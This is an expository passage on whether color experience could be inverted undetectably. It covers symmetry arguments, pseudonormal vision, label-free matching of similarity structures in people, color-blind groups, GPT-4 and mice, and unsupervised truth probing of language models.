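All four leave straight-line distances in these coordinates unchanged. They are automorphisms of the actual colors only if every color maps to an actual color and equal distances in the coordinates look like equal differences.

There is good reason to doubt both conditions. People can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. A half turn would therefore send some distinct bluish reds to the same yellowish green, and a person with that inversion would fail to tell apart stimuli that others can. This difference doesn't by itself rule out a red–green reversal, although the encyclopedia says it does. A red–green reversal leaves blue alone and sends the blue-to-red range to the blue-to-green range, so those are the ranges to compare.

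The Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colors, supplies the missing comparison by spacing five hues equally around a circle: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Blue to red is two steps, because purple lies in between, while blue to green, red to yellow and yellow to green are one step each. Each of Palmer's inversions maps the two-step range to a one-step range, so they all fail to preserve the distances between hues.

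If we look only at the spacing of these five hues, though, a different exchange preserves it. Yellow stays in place, red swaps with green, and blue swaps with purple, so neighbors on the circle stay neighbors. To rule this exchange out, we need some other fact, such as that one blue looks like a mixture of no other hues, while every purple looks both reddish and bluish. Whether color space is symmetrical thus depends on which relations we count as part of it.

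The philosopher C. L. Hardin is the best-known advocate of the view that color space has too many asymmetries for an inversion to be undetectable. Harrison first raised this type of objection in 1967. One asymmetry is that dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, whereas dark blue is still blue. Suppose someone has the yellow–blue and light–dark axes reversed. A lemon evokes in them the state that dark blue evokes in other people, and a chocolate bar evokes roughly the state that light blue does. This person should therefore find lemons and chocolate more alike in color than other people do. Another asymmetry is that a pale bluish red is pink and looks unlike its vivid version, while a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one.

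These asymmetries would appear in a dissimilarity matrix, but only if the stimuli include the relevant shades. An experiment that uses only vivid hues leaves out brown and pink, so its matrix may be more symmetrical than color experience is.

Philosophers who argue from the inverted spectrum have replied that the asymmetries are accidental. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that we know what it would be like to see only black, white and grays, as in old films, and that these shades have an obvious reversal. He thought it conceivable that full color experience could have been just as symmetrical. Ned Block argued that even if human color experience can't be inverted, other creatures' might be. For example, people may tend to name light red ("pink") but not light green because of their genes, and there could be people, perhaps genetically engineered, who find naming either one equally natural.

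Block argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Functionalism is meant to hold for every possible mind, so Block argues that a single possible creature with an undetectable inversion would refute it. Kalderon and Hilbert (2000), in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, therefore argue that every version of the inverted spectrum argument must be unsound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that any possible quality space must lack symmetries. The three grays show that some distance tables have symmetries, so their argument must depend on what makes something a space of experienced qualities.

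A researcher who compares real people doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an asymmetry in their color experience can help identify a match even if it is an accident of evolution. But exact symmetries can occur elsewhere, particularly in digital color. *inverting qualia with group theory*, a forum post, describes a color as a triple of red, green and blue values and treats inversions as reorderings of the three channels. All six possible orders preserve the straight-line distance between two triples. If each channel can also be reversed, a set of colors that fills the RGB cube evenly has 48 automorphisms.

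### Pigments in the wrong cones

The asymmetry argument assumes that the inverted person has the normal range of color experiences, but in response to different things. This assumption fails under one biological hypothesis.

The human retina contains three types of cone cells, which Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, calls R-, G- and B-cones, each normally with its own light-sensitive pigment. If *r*, *g* and *b* now stand for how strongly a light stimulates them, a simple model has two nerve channels that carry the comparisons

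*C*₁ = *r* − *g* and *C*₂ = *r* + *g* − *b*.

A positive *C*₁ makes a color look reddish and a negative one makes it look greenish. *C*₂ does the same for yellow and blue. In the usual forms of red–green blindness, R-cones and G-cones contain the same pigment. They respond equally to any light, so *C*₁ is always zero and nothing looks red or green.

Some red–green blind people have the G pigment in their R-cones, and others have the R pigment in their G-cones. If one person had the genes for both conditions, the two pigments would trade places. Vision scientists call such a person pseudonormal, and a 1974 estimate put the number at about 14 in 10,000 men. The wiring behind the cones would be unchanged, so each light would produce the normal *C*₂ but the opposite *C*₁. A light that stimulates the cones at *r* = 0.8, *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 gives most people *C*₁ = 0.3 and *C*₂ = 1.2, but would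 give a pseudonormal person −0.3 and 1.2. According to the model, what looks reddish to others would look about equally greenish to this person. The person would still call it "red", having learned color words from the same tomatoes and leaves as everyone else.

This mirroring leaves every distance between channel states unchanged. Another light, with *r* = 0.4, *g* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, gives *C*₁ = −0.2 and *C*₂ = 0.8. The two lights are about 0.64 apart for both a normal and a pseudonormal observer. Distances are preserved even if the whole collection of lights is asymmetric. For example, mirroring the unevenly spaced items A, B and C moves them from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, −1 and −3. The distances between them stay the same, so label-free matching pairs each item with itself, although the states of B and C have changed sign. Unlike an automorphism, which rearranges a fixed set of states, the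 mirroring can replace them with states that the normal observer never has.

This limits what Hardin's asymmetries can show. Suppose there are many distinguishable shades between blue and red because of how cones respond to light. A pseudonormal person would distinguish just as many shades between the same stimuli, even though their experiences would run from blue to green, so the asymmetry would not reveal the inversion. It would do so only if it arose later in visual processing, where the brain might treat a positive *C*₁ differently from a negative one.

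Nida-Rümelin regards that as an open empirical question. If red and green sensations have different innate effects on emotion, space perception or other senses, and learning doesn't override these effects, then sophisticated experiments could identify pseudonormal people. Otherwise, only examining the retina could. She uses this open question to argue against one version of functionalism, which defines seeing red by its typical causes and effects. That version must call it incoherent to suppose that a person could be inverted while all these causes and effects are normal. But she argues that no theory of mind should rule out as incoherent a hypothesis that color scientists seriously consider.

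A functionalist could try to avoid this problem by defining an R-cone by the light it responds to. A cone with the R pigment would then count as an R-cone wherever it sits, and nobody would be inverted. Nida-Rümelin replies with the case of an adult whose pigments are swapped overnight. This person would report that all reds and greens had changed, yet under the new definition nothing would have happened. The definition would also imply that the same brain state produces a sensation of red in one person and of green in another merely because different light caused it, even though the brain has no access to which light was the cause.

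Other objections are harder to answer. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999), a reply to Palmer, argues that symmetries permit undetectable changes in experience only if phenomenal internalism is true, meaning that what an experience is like depends entirely on what happens inside the person. On the rival view, an experience of red depends partly on the person's relation to colors in the world, so someone with mirrored channels might still see red when looking at a tomato. We can't tell from ratings which view is correct.

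It is also doubtful that pseudonormal people exist. The philosopher Peter Ross noted in 1999 that nobody knew whether anyone had switched pigments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes cases of inversion from this cause as unlikely. The hypothesis is still a useful model because it specifies a physical change that would alter the internal states without changing the ratings.

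### Almost symmetrical

Measured data hardly ever contain an exact automorphism. In a set of three or more items, any automorphism that moves an item requires some ratings to be equal, and ratings with decimals rarely are. But a table can be so close to symmetrical that noise determines the match.

Move C from 2 to 2.1, so that the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 1.1. Without noise, two systems with this structure have one perfect pairing. The reversed pairing costs only about 0.004, a hundredth of what it costs to misplace B. Now let *a* and *b* be the two gaps as measured in one system, and *a*′ and *b*′ the same gaps as measured in the other. Working out both costs gives

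cost of the reversed pairing − cost of the correct pairing = 4(*a* − *b*)(*a*′ − *b*′)/9.

The correct pairing wins only if the product is positive, which requires the same gap to be the larger one in both systems. If every measured distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, this happens about 86% of the time. It happens 64% of the time with errors of 0.1 and 54% with errors of 0.2, which is barely better than chance. Errors of 0.1 would hardly affect a labeled comparison, because the correlation between the two sets of distances would almost always stay above 0.9.

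More items can help because each pair whose distance the exchange would alter contributes a similar product. Many small asymmetries can then add up to a reliable decision, provided that both systems share them. If they don't, the wrong match can score best even without noise. Suppose two systems both order the grays from dark to light, but one has a slightly larger gap at the dark end and the other at the light end. The product is then negative, so label-free matching pairs the grays in reverse order although neither system is inverted.

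A reversed match is therefore weak evidence of an inversion if the straight match fits almost as well. Researchers who run hundreds of searches can check this by comparing the best reversed plan with the best straight plan, instead of looking only at the best plan overall. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if red–green inversion changes behavior in principle, the differences might be extremely subtle, so it doesn't follow that we can know whether it occurs.

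### Adding a relation

When distances fit more than one answer equally well, another kind of relation may show which is right. A method for reading truth out of language models provides a clear example because it leaves only two possible answers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out from a model's activations alone which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a pair of statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. The model processes both, and a simple probe converts each activation pattern into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers first subtract the average pattern of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and likewise for "no", so that the probe doesn't just pick up the last word. They then train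 the probe, without any correct answers, to minimize the average over all pairs of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are its outputs for the two statements. The left-hand term is small if the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" has a loss of 0.01, and so does the opposite probe, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. A statement and its negation still have opposite truth values if we swap "true" and "false" everywhere, so the swap is an automorphism of negation. (If the two outputs don't add up to exactly 1, the losses can differ a little, but the difference doesn't depend on which statement is true.) Burns and colleagues state that the loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means yes.

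The reported accuracy is for whichever of the two readings better matched the correct answers. Across ten datasets, and excluding a model that had trained on most of them, it averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% when the models answered directly. Keeping the better reading inflates the score only slightly. On a test set of 400 questions, it would raise random guessing from 50% to about 52%. But without the correct answers, there is no way to tell which reading is better, and choosing the wrong one turns 71% accuracy into 29%.

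In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how one could "in principle" tell which side of the probe means true, if the model also represents the truth of compound statements. Take two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237". One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The probe should therefore put the "and" statement on the false side. Conjunction can identify the sides because, unlike negation, it doesn't treat true and false alike.

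Burns and colleagues call this "completely unsupervised", and it works without knowing whether any single statement is true. But it requires knowing that the word "and" expresses conjunction. If we swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or", all the rules of logic hold again, so we again can't tell true from false. An added relation can break a symmetry only if we can recognize that relation in both systems, which itself takes a small amount of outside knowledge.

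Many features other than truth also take opposite values on the two members of a pair, and conjunction alone might not solve this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference in wording need not be the model's knowledge, although the original method implicitly assumes it is. A researcher may therefore resolve the sign of a direction that isn't the truth direction.

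For color, the obvious relations to add lie outside the similarity ratings. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply to Palmer, argues that what it is like to see a color also depends on how colors relate to things outside the color space. People can say, for example, which light looks purely green, with no trace of blue or yellow. Rotating a perfectly even hue circle slightly would leave every distance unchanged but move pure green to another light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1968 experiment in which 50 people with normal color vision placed pure green anywhere from 490 to 520 nanometers. To someone whose pure green lies in the middle of that range, one end looks distinctly bluish and the other distinctly yellowish.

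The same question would not expose a pseudonormal person, because pure green requires *C*₂ to be zero and exchanging the pigments doesn't affect *C*₂. A relation that treats red and green differently would help, and the usual suggestion is warmth: red is a "warm" color, and green and blue are cooler. But warmth helps only if it belongs to the internal state. If people call red warm because fires and embers are red, a person with inverted experiences would have learned to use "warm" for whatever color experience fire gives them, and would answer like everyone else. Taniguchi and colleagues likewise caution that a match in the structure of language doesn't guarantee one in the structure of experience.

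It is unclear whether warmth is learned in this way. In *The Language of Colour*, Unwin (2012) objects to Hardin that we don't understand terms like "warm" and "cool" well enough, and would first need to know the neurological basis of such associations. A dissertation by Manalansan (2025) finds that people's warm and cool ratings align well with asymmetries already present in perceptually uniform color spaces, which are built so that equal distances look like equal differences. That makes warmth seem less arbitrary. But if the ratings largely follow an asymmetry already present in the distances, they add less independent information than Hardin's argument needs.

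### Reading a network's states

We can record a network's activations as well as its ratings. Suppose we swap a network's activation patterns for red and green and rewire its last layer to match. If the swap follows an exact symmetry, neither the network's color naming nor any distance between its patterns reveals it. But if we have the network from before the swap, we can show both versions a red patch and compare their activations. This reveals the swap because we can match each unit with itself in the earlier version.

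Separately trained networks don't have matching units in this sense, and people often assume that the axes of a language model's activation space (one per unit) are arbitrary. If they were, one network's states could be a rotated or mirrored version of another's, and there would be no fact about which axes, or which ends of them, correspond. We could compare only distances and angles, so the limit from symmetry would apply in full.

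de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this assumption on 12 models from six families. They gave pairs of models the same 627 sentences and matched each unit of one model to the unit of the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then measured the correlation of the matched units on sentences they had held back. Next, they rotated one model's activation space at random, which preserves every distance, and repeated the matching. If axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

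Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models. It also reduced the match between single units and brain activity in people reading the same sentences, by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. Before rotation, units also better matched linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone. But some rotations aligned the models far better than their original axes did. The researchers conclude that the axes are "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor fully shared.

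Most of this preference comes from training. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, mainly in the later stages. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the update size separately for each weight.

These results show that activations contain information about orientation that a table of straight-line distances lacks, so a symmetry of the distances need not be a symmetry of the whole network. But de Varda and colleagues compared the original axes with random rotations, which is a different task from distinguishing two specific orientations, such as a normal and an inverted one. Their method also requires knowing which sentence is which, so as it stands it doesn't break ties for label-free matching. And because it pairs units by the absolute size of their correlation, it can match units that respond in opposite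 directions. A red–green inversion might be such a change of sign, and to catch it, researchers would have to track the sign of each correlation.

Vision networks may be a better place to look, because earlier work found that their original axes, like those of sensory areas in the brain, come much closer to the best possible alignment than language models' axes do.

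## Color similarity in people and in language models

Pseudonormal people may not exist, so researchers can't use them to test label-free matching. The best substitute is red–green color blindness, which is common and can be confirmed with a short screening test. It also changes how similar colors look to one another. Some reds and greens that look very different to most people are hard for a color-blind person to tell apart. If label-free matching works, two groups with typical color vision should match, as should two color-blind groups, but a typical group and a color-blind group should match less well.

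### Ratings from 683 people

Kawakita and colleagues (2025) recruited native English speakers online. On each trial, two colored circles appeared on a gray background for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated on an eight-step scale how different they looked. The brief display kept people from studying some pairs longer than others. Each person rated a random selection of pairs, then rated the same pairs again.

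The second round made careless answers easier to spot. The researchers removed anyone whose answers in the two rounds correlated below 0.5, along with people who failed too many attention checks, which told them to click a particular number. Of 488 people from the general population, 426 remained. The criteria for this group didn't include a color vision test, so a few of the 426 may have been color-blind.

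Another 548 people described themselves as color-blind. They took a modified Ishihara test, in which viewers read numbers made of colored dots on a series of plates. Reading 16 of the plates requires typical color vision, and the researchers removed people who read more than 80% of these correctly. The other 12 plates had altered colors so that color-blind people could read them too, so anyone who did badly on them was probably pretending. After these and the general checks, 257 people (47%) remained. The plates didn't test for the rarer blue–yellow form, so nearly all of the 257 probably had some degree of red–green color blindness.

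No one had rated enough pairs to fill a matrix, so the researchers drew 128 people at random, took 75 ratings from each, and fitted one embedding to all 9,600 ratings. That is only about two ratings per pair, so the embedding estimates much of the matrix from the other distances. They did the same for another 128 people, matched the two matrices, and repeated the procedure for 20 random pairs of groups.

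### Matches within and between the groups

The table gives the average matching rates over the 20 pairs of groups. The correlations come from one example of each comparison, which the paper presents in detail.

| Groups compared | Correlation (example) | Matching rate | Top-3 rate | Top-5 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Color-blind and color-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
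| Typical and color-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance level | – | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Two typical groups matched about half of the 93 colors exactly. The true counterpart was among the top five matches for 94% of the colors, so it usually had a good share of the weight even when another color ranked first. Some of the shades differ only slightly, and two ratings per pair are too few to separate them reliably.

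The color-blind groups did slightly better, although their members differed in how severe their color blindness was. This doesn't show that color-blind people are more alike than others, because results varied widely from one split to the next. The example pair of typical groups reached only 38%.

The 20 repetitions are also not fully independent, because each one divides nearly the same people, 256 of the 257 color-blind participants, into two groups of 128. The consistent results show that it hardly matters who ends up in which group, but they don't show whether a new sample of people would produce the same rates.

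Between typical and color-blind groups, only three or four of the 93 colors were matched correctly on average, when guessing would get one right. The matching rate can also be low when one structure is a rearranged copy of the other, as with the reversed items A, B and C, but then the fit would be about as good as it was within the groups. Kawakita and colleagues found that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance was consistently higher between typical and color-blind groups than within either kind. So color-blind people's similarity structure has a different shape, rather than being the typical structure with the colors rearranged.

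### How one short distance can block a match

The example embeddings have a similar overall layout, but reds and greens lie far apart for the typical group and close together for the color-blind group. Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference is probably why the match failed. Ekman's four colors show how moving colors closer together in one part of the layout can cause mismatches everywhere else.

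Suppose a color-blind person has the same six dissimilarities as Ekman's participants, except that green and red are only 50 apart instead of 99. A labeled comparison would find five of the six values unchanged. Without labels, the best of the 24 possible pairings matches typical blue with color-blind yellow, green with blue, yellow with green, and red with red:

| Typical pair | Value | Same pair, color-blind | Its partner in the best match | Value |
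|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow–red | 72 | 72 | Green–red | 50 |
| Blue–red | 86 | 86 | Yellow–red | 72 |
| Blue–green | 91 | 91 | Blue–yellow | 96 |
| Green–yellow | 92 | 92 | Blue–green | 91 |
| Blue–yellow | 96 | 96 | Green–yellow | 92 |
| Green–red | 99 | 50 | Blue–red | 86 |

The correct pairing has one large error of 49, or 2,401 when squared, while the wrong pairing has six smaller errors whose squares add up to only 891. The wrong pairing matches the new short distance between green and red to the shortest distance in the typical structure, between yellow and red, because that adds the least error. The other colors then have to be matched to fit. Only red is matched correctly, and one correct match out of four is the chance level.

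With 93 colors, many more distances constrain each color's position, so the real failure may have happened differently. But the larger number of colors does explain how the correlation can be as high as 0.66. If 20 of the colors were reddish and 20 greenish, only 400 of the 4,278 pairs would combine a reddish color with a greenish one. Errors in about a tenth of the pairs leave most of the correlation intact, while a label-free match has to find one arrangement that fits all the pairs at once. Kawakita and colleagues also ran simulations in which every pair of matrices correlated at about 0.7. The matching rate ranged from nearly perfect to chance, depending on how the two structures differed.

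Differences between the two groups' tasks may also have contributed to the failure. Typical participants rated the colors from 0 to 7, whereas color-blind participants used a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero. Both scales have eight steps, but people may use a scale with a visible midpoint differently. The circles also appeared in slightly different positions. Every match between the groups used ratings from both versions of the task, while matches within a group used only one. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since the most obvious difference between the embeddings is the one that color blindness predicts. Still, the researchers could have ruled it out by giving some typical participants the other version.

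The matching rate showed that the two structures differ, but the researchers located the difference by looking at plots of the embeddings with each point drawn in its own color, which requires the labels. They also knew in advance, from the Ishihara test, that the groups differed. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a known difference. A failed match would be harder to interpret if nobody had reason to think the two groups were different.

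### What group averages can't tell us about individuals

Locke asked about two people, but a match between groups is weak evidence about any two of their members. The typical groups could have matched even if some participants had an inversion that changes similarity ratings.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the population has the same exchange π, such as one that swaps red with green, and everyone else has the matrix *D*. In a large group, the average matrix is

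*D*_avg(*i*, *j*) = (1 − *f*) *D*(*i*, *j*) + *f D*(π(*i*), π(*j*)).

If the exchange undoes itself when applied twice, as a swap does, then

*D*_avg(*i*, *j*) − *D*_avg(π(*i*), π(*j*)) = (1 − 2*f*) [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*(π(*i*), π(*j*))].

The bracket on the right is the asymmetry that distinguishes the normal arrangement from the exchanged one. If one person in ten is inverted, averaging shrinks this asymmetry to 80% of its size. In Ekman's data, yellow would be 74 from red and 90 from green, instead of 72 and 92. Random assignment puts about the same share of inverted people into each group, so both averages would show the same slightly weakened asymmetry, and red would still match red. The asymmetry would vanish only if half the population were inverted.

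The result makes it unlikely that typical people divide evenly into those with normal and those with inverted color experience, at least for an inversion that would change the ratings, but it doesn't rule out an inverted minority. A University of Tokyo press release also describes the successful alignment as "at the group level", a qualification that people can easily drop when they retell the result.

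Comparing two individuals requires each to rate far more pairs. Kawakita and colleagues tried groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, and only the largest groups matched clearly above chance in every random sample. From this they estimate that one person would need to give more than 4,000 ratings, nearly one for each pair of the 93 colors. Participants completed 344 trials in about 40 minutes, so 4,000 would take almost eight hours.

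Even this may be too few, since the largest groups supplied 9,600 ratings each, more than twice the proposed number. One person might need fewer, because their ratings don't include disagreements between people, but we don't know how much more consistent one person is than a group over eight hours of rating colors.

Comparisons between individuals would also be more sensitive to equipment, because the participants used their own screens. *Why do people see colours differently?* (Dumé, 2026) reports on a University College London team's proposed explanation for why the same colors sometimes look different on different displays. Averaging over 128 people removes much of this variation, but in a comparison of two people at home, a difference between the screens could be mistaken for a difference between the viewers.

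Kawakita and colleagues planned to collect complete sets of ratings from individuals. More than a year later, *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026), which uses the mathematics of symmetry to describe experiences, still presented such comparisons as future experiments. It recommends comparing whole structures, because two structures that match in part may differ elsewhere.

There is some evidence that individuals differ systematically in how they judge color similarity. In an experiment with 58 colors, participants judged the colors in groups of three, and the researchers fitted a separate three-dimensional embedding to each person's answers. Each person's embedding predicted their held-out answers better than other people's embeddings or the LAB color space did. The embeddings also fell into two clusters, one with more distinct color categories and one with a more continuous arrangement.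 These comparisons used the colors' labels, so they show that people's distances differ but not whether two people's colors could be matched without labels. Stable differences could make label-free matching harder between individuals than between groups, where the differences partly average out.

### Children and adults

With fewer colors, one person can rate every pair. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* describes a study published in 2025 in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues used nine colors, which make 36 pairs, and a touch-panel task simple enough for three-year-olds. Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults rated each pair on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", some online and some in person.

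The researchers found that children's similarity structures closely resembled those of adults in both countries, even though children's use of color words changes a great deal over the ages studied. Only about half of the three-year-olds completed the task with reliable answers, so the evidence for the youngest age comes from a selected group.

The researchers also took more care over screens in part of the study. According to *The double-pass correlation* (2026), which reanalyzes one of the experiments, children aged 3 to 6 and adults did the task on a phone with a calibrated display, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Kyoto University reports that the testing environment made surprisingly little difference to the results.

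This study is sometimes discussed with the 93-color one, but at least one of its central comparisons used labels. The researchers correlated each participant's ratings with the adult average for the same pairs, as in RSA, so the result doesn't show that a child's red would match the adults' red without the labels.

Label-free matching would be easy to run on these data, because a computer can check all 362,880 ways to match the two sets of nine colors. But the result might not be decisive, because each of a single person's 36 ratings has only four possible values. Many distances would therefore be tied, and several pairings could fit about equally well.

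The study also reported small changes with age for certain pairs of colors. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) show that noise alone could produce these changes. To simulate a child, they took a randomly chosen adult's ratings, replaced some with random answers (20% for a three-year-old, falling to 5% for a twelve-year-old) and added random variation that also shrank with age. The simulated children showed the same age trends as the real ones.

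This happens because a rating can't go beyond the end of the scale. Suppose people of every age think a pair of colors deserves the lowest rating, 1. Random answers on a four-point scale average 2.5, so a three-year-old who answers randomly 20% of the time will average 1.3, and a twelve-year-old who does so 5% of the time will average about 1.08. So the average approaches the adult value as children get older, even though they all see the pair the same way.

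Bosten and Franklin's simulation challenges only the reported differences between children and adults. If noise explains those differences, the underlying structures could be even more alike than they appear, and Moriguchi's team maintained in a published reply that they are similar. But Bosten and Franklin also doubt that such ratings measure experience in particular. Models of the basic color signals early in the visual system already account well for the structure of similarity judgments, and a change at any stage from the cones to the cortex could alter the ratings. The same objection applies to the 93-color study.

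### GPT-4 and the color spaces

Kawakita and colleagues (2024) matched the color similarity ratings of people with typical color vision with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparison, they also used distances in the LAB and RGB color spaces. The table also includes their color-blind group.

| Compared with typical people | Rank correlation | Matching rate | Colors matched (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
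| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| Color-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% | 7 |

By correlation, LAB comes close to GPT-4 and is well ahead of GPT-3.5. But in the label-free comparison, GPT-4 matched people on almost every color, while LAB did worse than GPT-3.5. The exact matches also understate the advantage of GPT-3.5 over the color spaces. In its transport plan, most colors went to themselves or to similar colors, while the plans for LAB and RGB had no such pattern.

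Both GPT models date from 2023, and far more capable models have replaced them, so these results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of language models.

The comparison with the color spaces makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply calculated its ratings from the HEX codes it received. These codes directly encode amounts of red, green and blue, so the easiest calculation would be the distance between two codes. The RGB model uses that distance, and it matched people on only five colors. Converting the codes to LAB would have done no better. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the GPT models' ratings reflect something they learned from their training data, which in GPT-4's case included images as well as text.

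### Why 91.4% isn't better than 51%

GPT-4 matched typical people on 91.4% of the colors, while two groups of typical people matched each other on 51%. The two percentages come from different kinds of matrices, so they are not evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with one another.

The human matrix in the 2024 study averaged the ratings of all 426 typical participants. Each person rated up to 162 pairs, so each pair received up to 16 ratings, compared with about two in a group of 128. The researchers used these averages directly, whereas in 2025 they fitted an embedding and calculated the distances from that. They also had GPT-4 rate every pair five times and averaged the results. The 2024 comparison was therefore between a well-measured human matrix and a complete matrix from a single model, whereas both matrices in 2025 were sparse and noisy.

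Noise strongly affects matching rates, as the failure of the smaller human groups shows. The 51% better describes what the method can achieve with 9,600 ratings on each side than how much people agree. For a fair comparison, researchers could match GPT-4 with random groups of 128 people and process the ratings as in 2025. They could also split the 426 participants into two groups of 213 and average the ratings directly, as in 2024, though each half would still be noisier than the full sample.

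The matching rate between color-blind and typical participants also depends on how much data went into the matrices and how the researchers processed them, so it is not a fixed property of color-blind vision. The rate was 7.5% in 2024 and averaged 3.8% in 2025, even though the participants were the same.

### What the model had to go on

The instructions for the GPT models began with "People described pairs of colors using their hex codes." The models then had to give a rating from 0 to 7, with the same descriptions that human participants saw during practice, such as "Very Similar" for 0 and 1. Since the instructions mentioned people, a model could treat the task as predicting what a person would say. A good prediction shows that the model has information about human color similarity, but the model may not use that information in other color tasks.

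The researchers couldn't check this directly because GPT-4's embeddings were not available to them in January 2024. They recommend comparing the internal representations themselves, since human-like ratings could come from a different internal arrangement.

The researchers also showed color patches instead of HEX codes to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It again matched typical people well, though at a slightly lower rate, so the match doesn't depend on HEX codes. But this test also used ratings, so it didn't measure internal states either.

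The human participants and most of the models' training text probably shared a language, which may have helped the models match human judgments. Kawakita and colleagues presume that GPT-4 learned mainly from English, and their participants were native English speakers. If English color words influence how people judge similarity, the model could have picked up the same influence from text. Moriguchi's results in Japan and China make a large language effect seem less likely, but they cover only nine colors, too few to test the fine distinctions needed to match 93.

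### Color knowledge without sight

Neither a model trained only on text nor a person blind from birth has ever seen a color, but both can learn a good deal about colors from what people say. The question is how much of the similarity structure they can learn this way.

*The Enigma of Number* (2011), a study of how children learn number words, reports that blind children use color words in familiar phrases such as "yellow banana" but can't pick out new objects by color. Young sighted children begin in much the same way. They say color words early on but don't reliably apply them to unfamiliar objects, even though they can see the colors. Correct use in familiar phrases therefore shows only that a child has learned which words go together. The child has to learn separately which range of hues each word refers to.

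A text-only model, like the blind child, learns color words from their use, but HEX codes partly substitute for the missing link between words and colors. Each code specifies a screen color, and people often write codes next to color names in web pages and design guides. A model can therefore learn to call a new code "orange", which is a little like recognizing the color of a new object. A blind person could do the same with a device that reads out the code of whatever it points at, if they had learned which codes go with which names.

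This makes it misleading to compare GPT-3.5's matching rate of 11.8% with what blind people know about color. A fairer test would give GPT-3.5 and blind people only color names, ask them to rate every pair for similarity, and match the results with sighted people's ratings of the actual colors. Because English doesn't have 93 common color names, the test would have to use a smaller set, so it would test broad relations rather than fine shades.

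It is also unclear how much learning from images helped GPT-4. It matched people on 85 colors, while GPT-3.5 did so on only 11, but GPT-4 was also a newer and more capable model with different training text. To measure the contribution of vision, researchers would need models that differ in little else. *Alignment and Refinement* describes a related project that compares 21 neural networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language, to test whether language moves color categories toward shared positions or sharpens existing ones. The comparison uses RSA, so it assumes the pairing of the colors.

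Comparing how color-blind people rate color names and color patches could also separate the two sources of knowledge. They can learn from conversation that most people consider red and green very different, even if the two look alike to them. Their ratings of color names might therefore match those of people with typical color vision, while their ratings of color patches would not. Kawakita and colleagues' participants saw patches without names for only a quarter of a second, so they had little opportunity to use such knowledge in their ratings.

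GPT-4's results fit this distinction. Its ratings matched those of color-blind people on just one of the 93 colors, although the two matrices correlated at 0.67. GPT-4 matched typical people far better than color-blind people did, as we would expect if it had learned from descriptions and images made mostly by people with typical color vision. But color-blind people see colors, and nothing in these data indicates that GPT-4 does. Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that language models in general can produce similarity structures that match those of typical people, but that it doesn't follow that they have conscious experiences of color.

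## Neural responses across individuals and species

Color ratings may reflect what people know about colors as well as what they see, and mice can't provide them. Researchers can instead build a dissimilarity matrix from the brain activity that each picture evokes. Takeda and colleagues did this for mice and people who had looked at natural scenes, then matched the scenes without using labels, but only within each species.

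### Mice

The mouse data came from the public Allen Brain Observatory and were recorded with Neuropixels probes, which pick up the electrical impulses of many single neurons at once. Thirty-two mice saw each of 118 black-and-white photographs 50 times, and the researchers averaged each neuron's responses to each photograph.

One mouse contributed only about 60 neurons per brain area, so the researchers pooled animals. They divided the mice at random into two groups of 16 and treated all the neurons in a group as if they belonged to one animal, a "pseudo-mouse" with 400 to 1,200 neurons per area. They matched the two pseudo-mice and repeated the procedure for 10 random divisions. These are the average matching rates for the same area in both pseudo-mice:

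| Area | Matching rate |
|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (VISp) | 93.6% |
| Rostrolateral visual area (VISrl) | 71.1% |
| Lateromedial visual area (VISl) | 47.4% |
| Anterolateral visual area (VISal) | 90.2% |
| Posteromedial visual area (VISpm) | 88.9% |
| Anteromedial visual area (VISam) | 100% |
| Visual thalamus (LGd) | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus (CA1) | 0.8% |
| Chance level | 0.85% |

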